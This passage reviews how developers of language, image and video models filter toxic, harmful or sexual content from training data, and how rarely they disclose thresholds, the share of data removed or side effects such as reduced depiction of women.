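Meta chose not to remove toxic text from the pretraining data for Llama 2, its family of language models. *Llama 2* (2023) says that keeping this text may make the models better at tasks such as detecting hate speech and lowers the risk of accidentally filtering out some demographic groups. A classifier gave about 0.2% of the documents a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. That share is probably too low because, as *Dolma* (2024) explains, the score was an average over a document's lines, which hides short abusive passages.

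The smallest Llama 2 model generated less toxic text than its predecessor, but the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models generated more than theirs. Meta speculates that Llama 2 did no better than other models on toxicity because of the light filtering. It also mentions the larger dataset and a different mix of sources as possible reasons for the increase. Separating these explanations would require a more heavily filtered version of Llama 2 for comparison.

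For PaLM 2 (2023), Google added control tokens for toxicity to part of the pretraining text, a form of conditional training. *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (2023) notes that Google used Perspective scores in training. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* points out that labels depend on the classifier's biases, as filters do, and that anyone who can choose the label can ask for toxic text.

More recent reports vary in how much they disclose. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, its open-weight language models from 2025, describes filtering out harmful text, especially hazardous biology, with filters built for GPT-4o. It gives no threshold, retention rate or measurement of any lost performance. Apertus's rule of dropping the most toxic 5% in each language fixes the retention rate, but the score at the cutoff varies between languages. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives detailed retention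 rates for quality filtering. It also reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, but those figures reflect training after pretraining as well as the choice of data.

Some filters have no threshold to disclose. A blocklist, for example, removes every site on it without scoring them. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) lists blocked websites, keywords and fixed rules among the most common ways to remove harmful text before training, and mentions one list of 13 million unsafe domains. A developer who uses such a list could still report how much text it removed.

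Where developers do use scores, the published details rarely allow outsiders to judge the choice:

| Model | Threshold | Share removed | Reported side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | Not given | About 5% | "Woman" down 14% in captions, "man" down 6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.1 | Not given | Far fewer people, no count |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.98 | Not given | Better images of people, no measurement |
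| DALL·E 3 | Not given | Not given | Less bias against women, no measurement |

Developers of video generators disclose even less. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten popular families of open-weight models and found only one technical report that mentioned filtering sexual content from the training data. That report, on Alibaba's Wan models, gives the subject one sentence. Wan models still accounted for 40% of the search results for video models in the sexual Reddit forums they checked, compared with 16% in ordinary ones. The filter may have been too loose, or users may have retrained the models on sexual videos afterwards. Knowing the threshold and the share of data removed would help outsiders tell which. Counting caption words before and after filtering, which took OpenAI a few minutes for DALL·E 2, would reveal some of the side effects.
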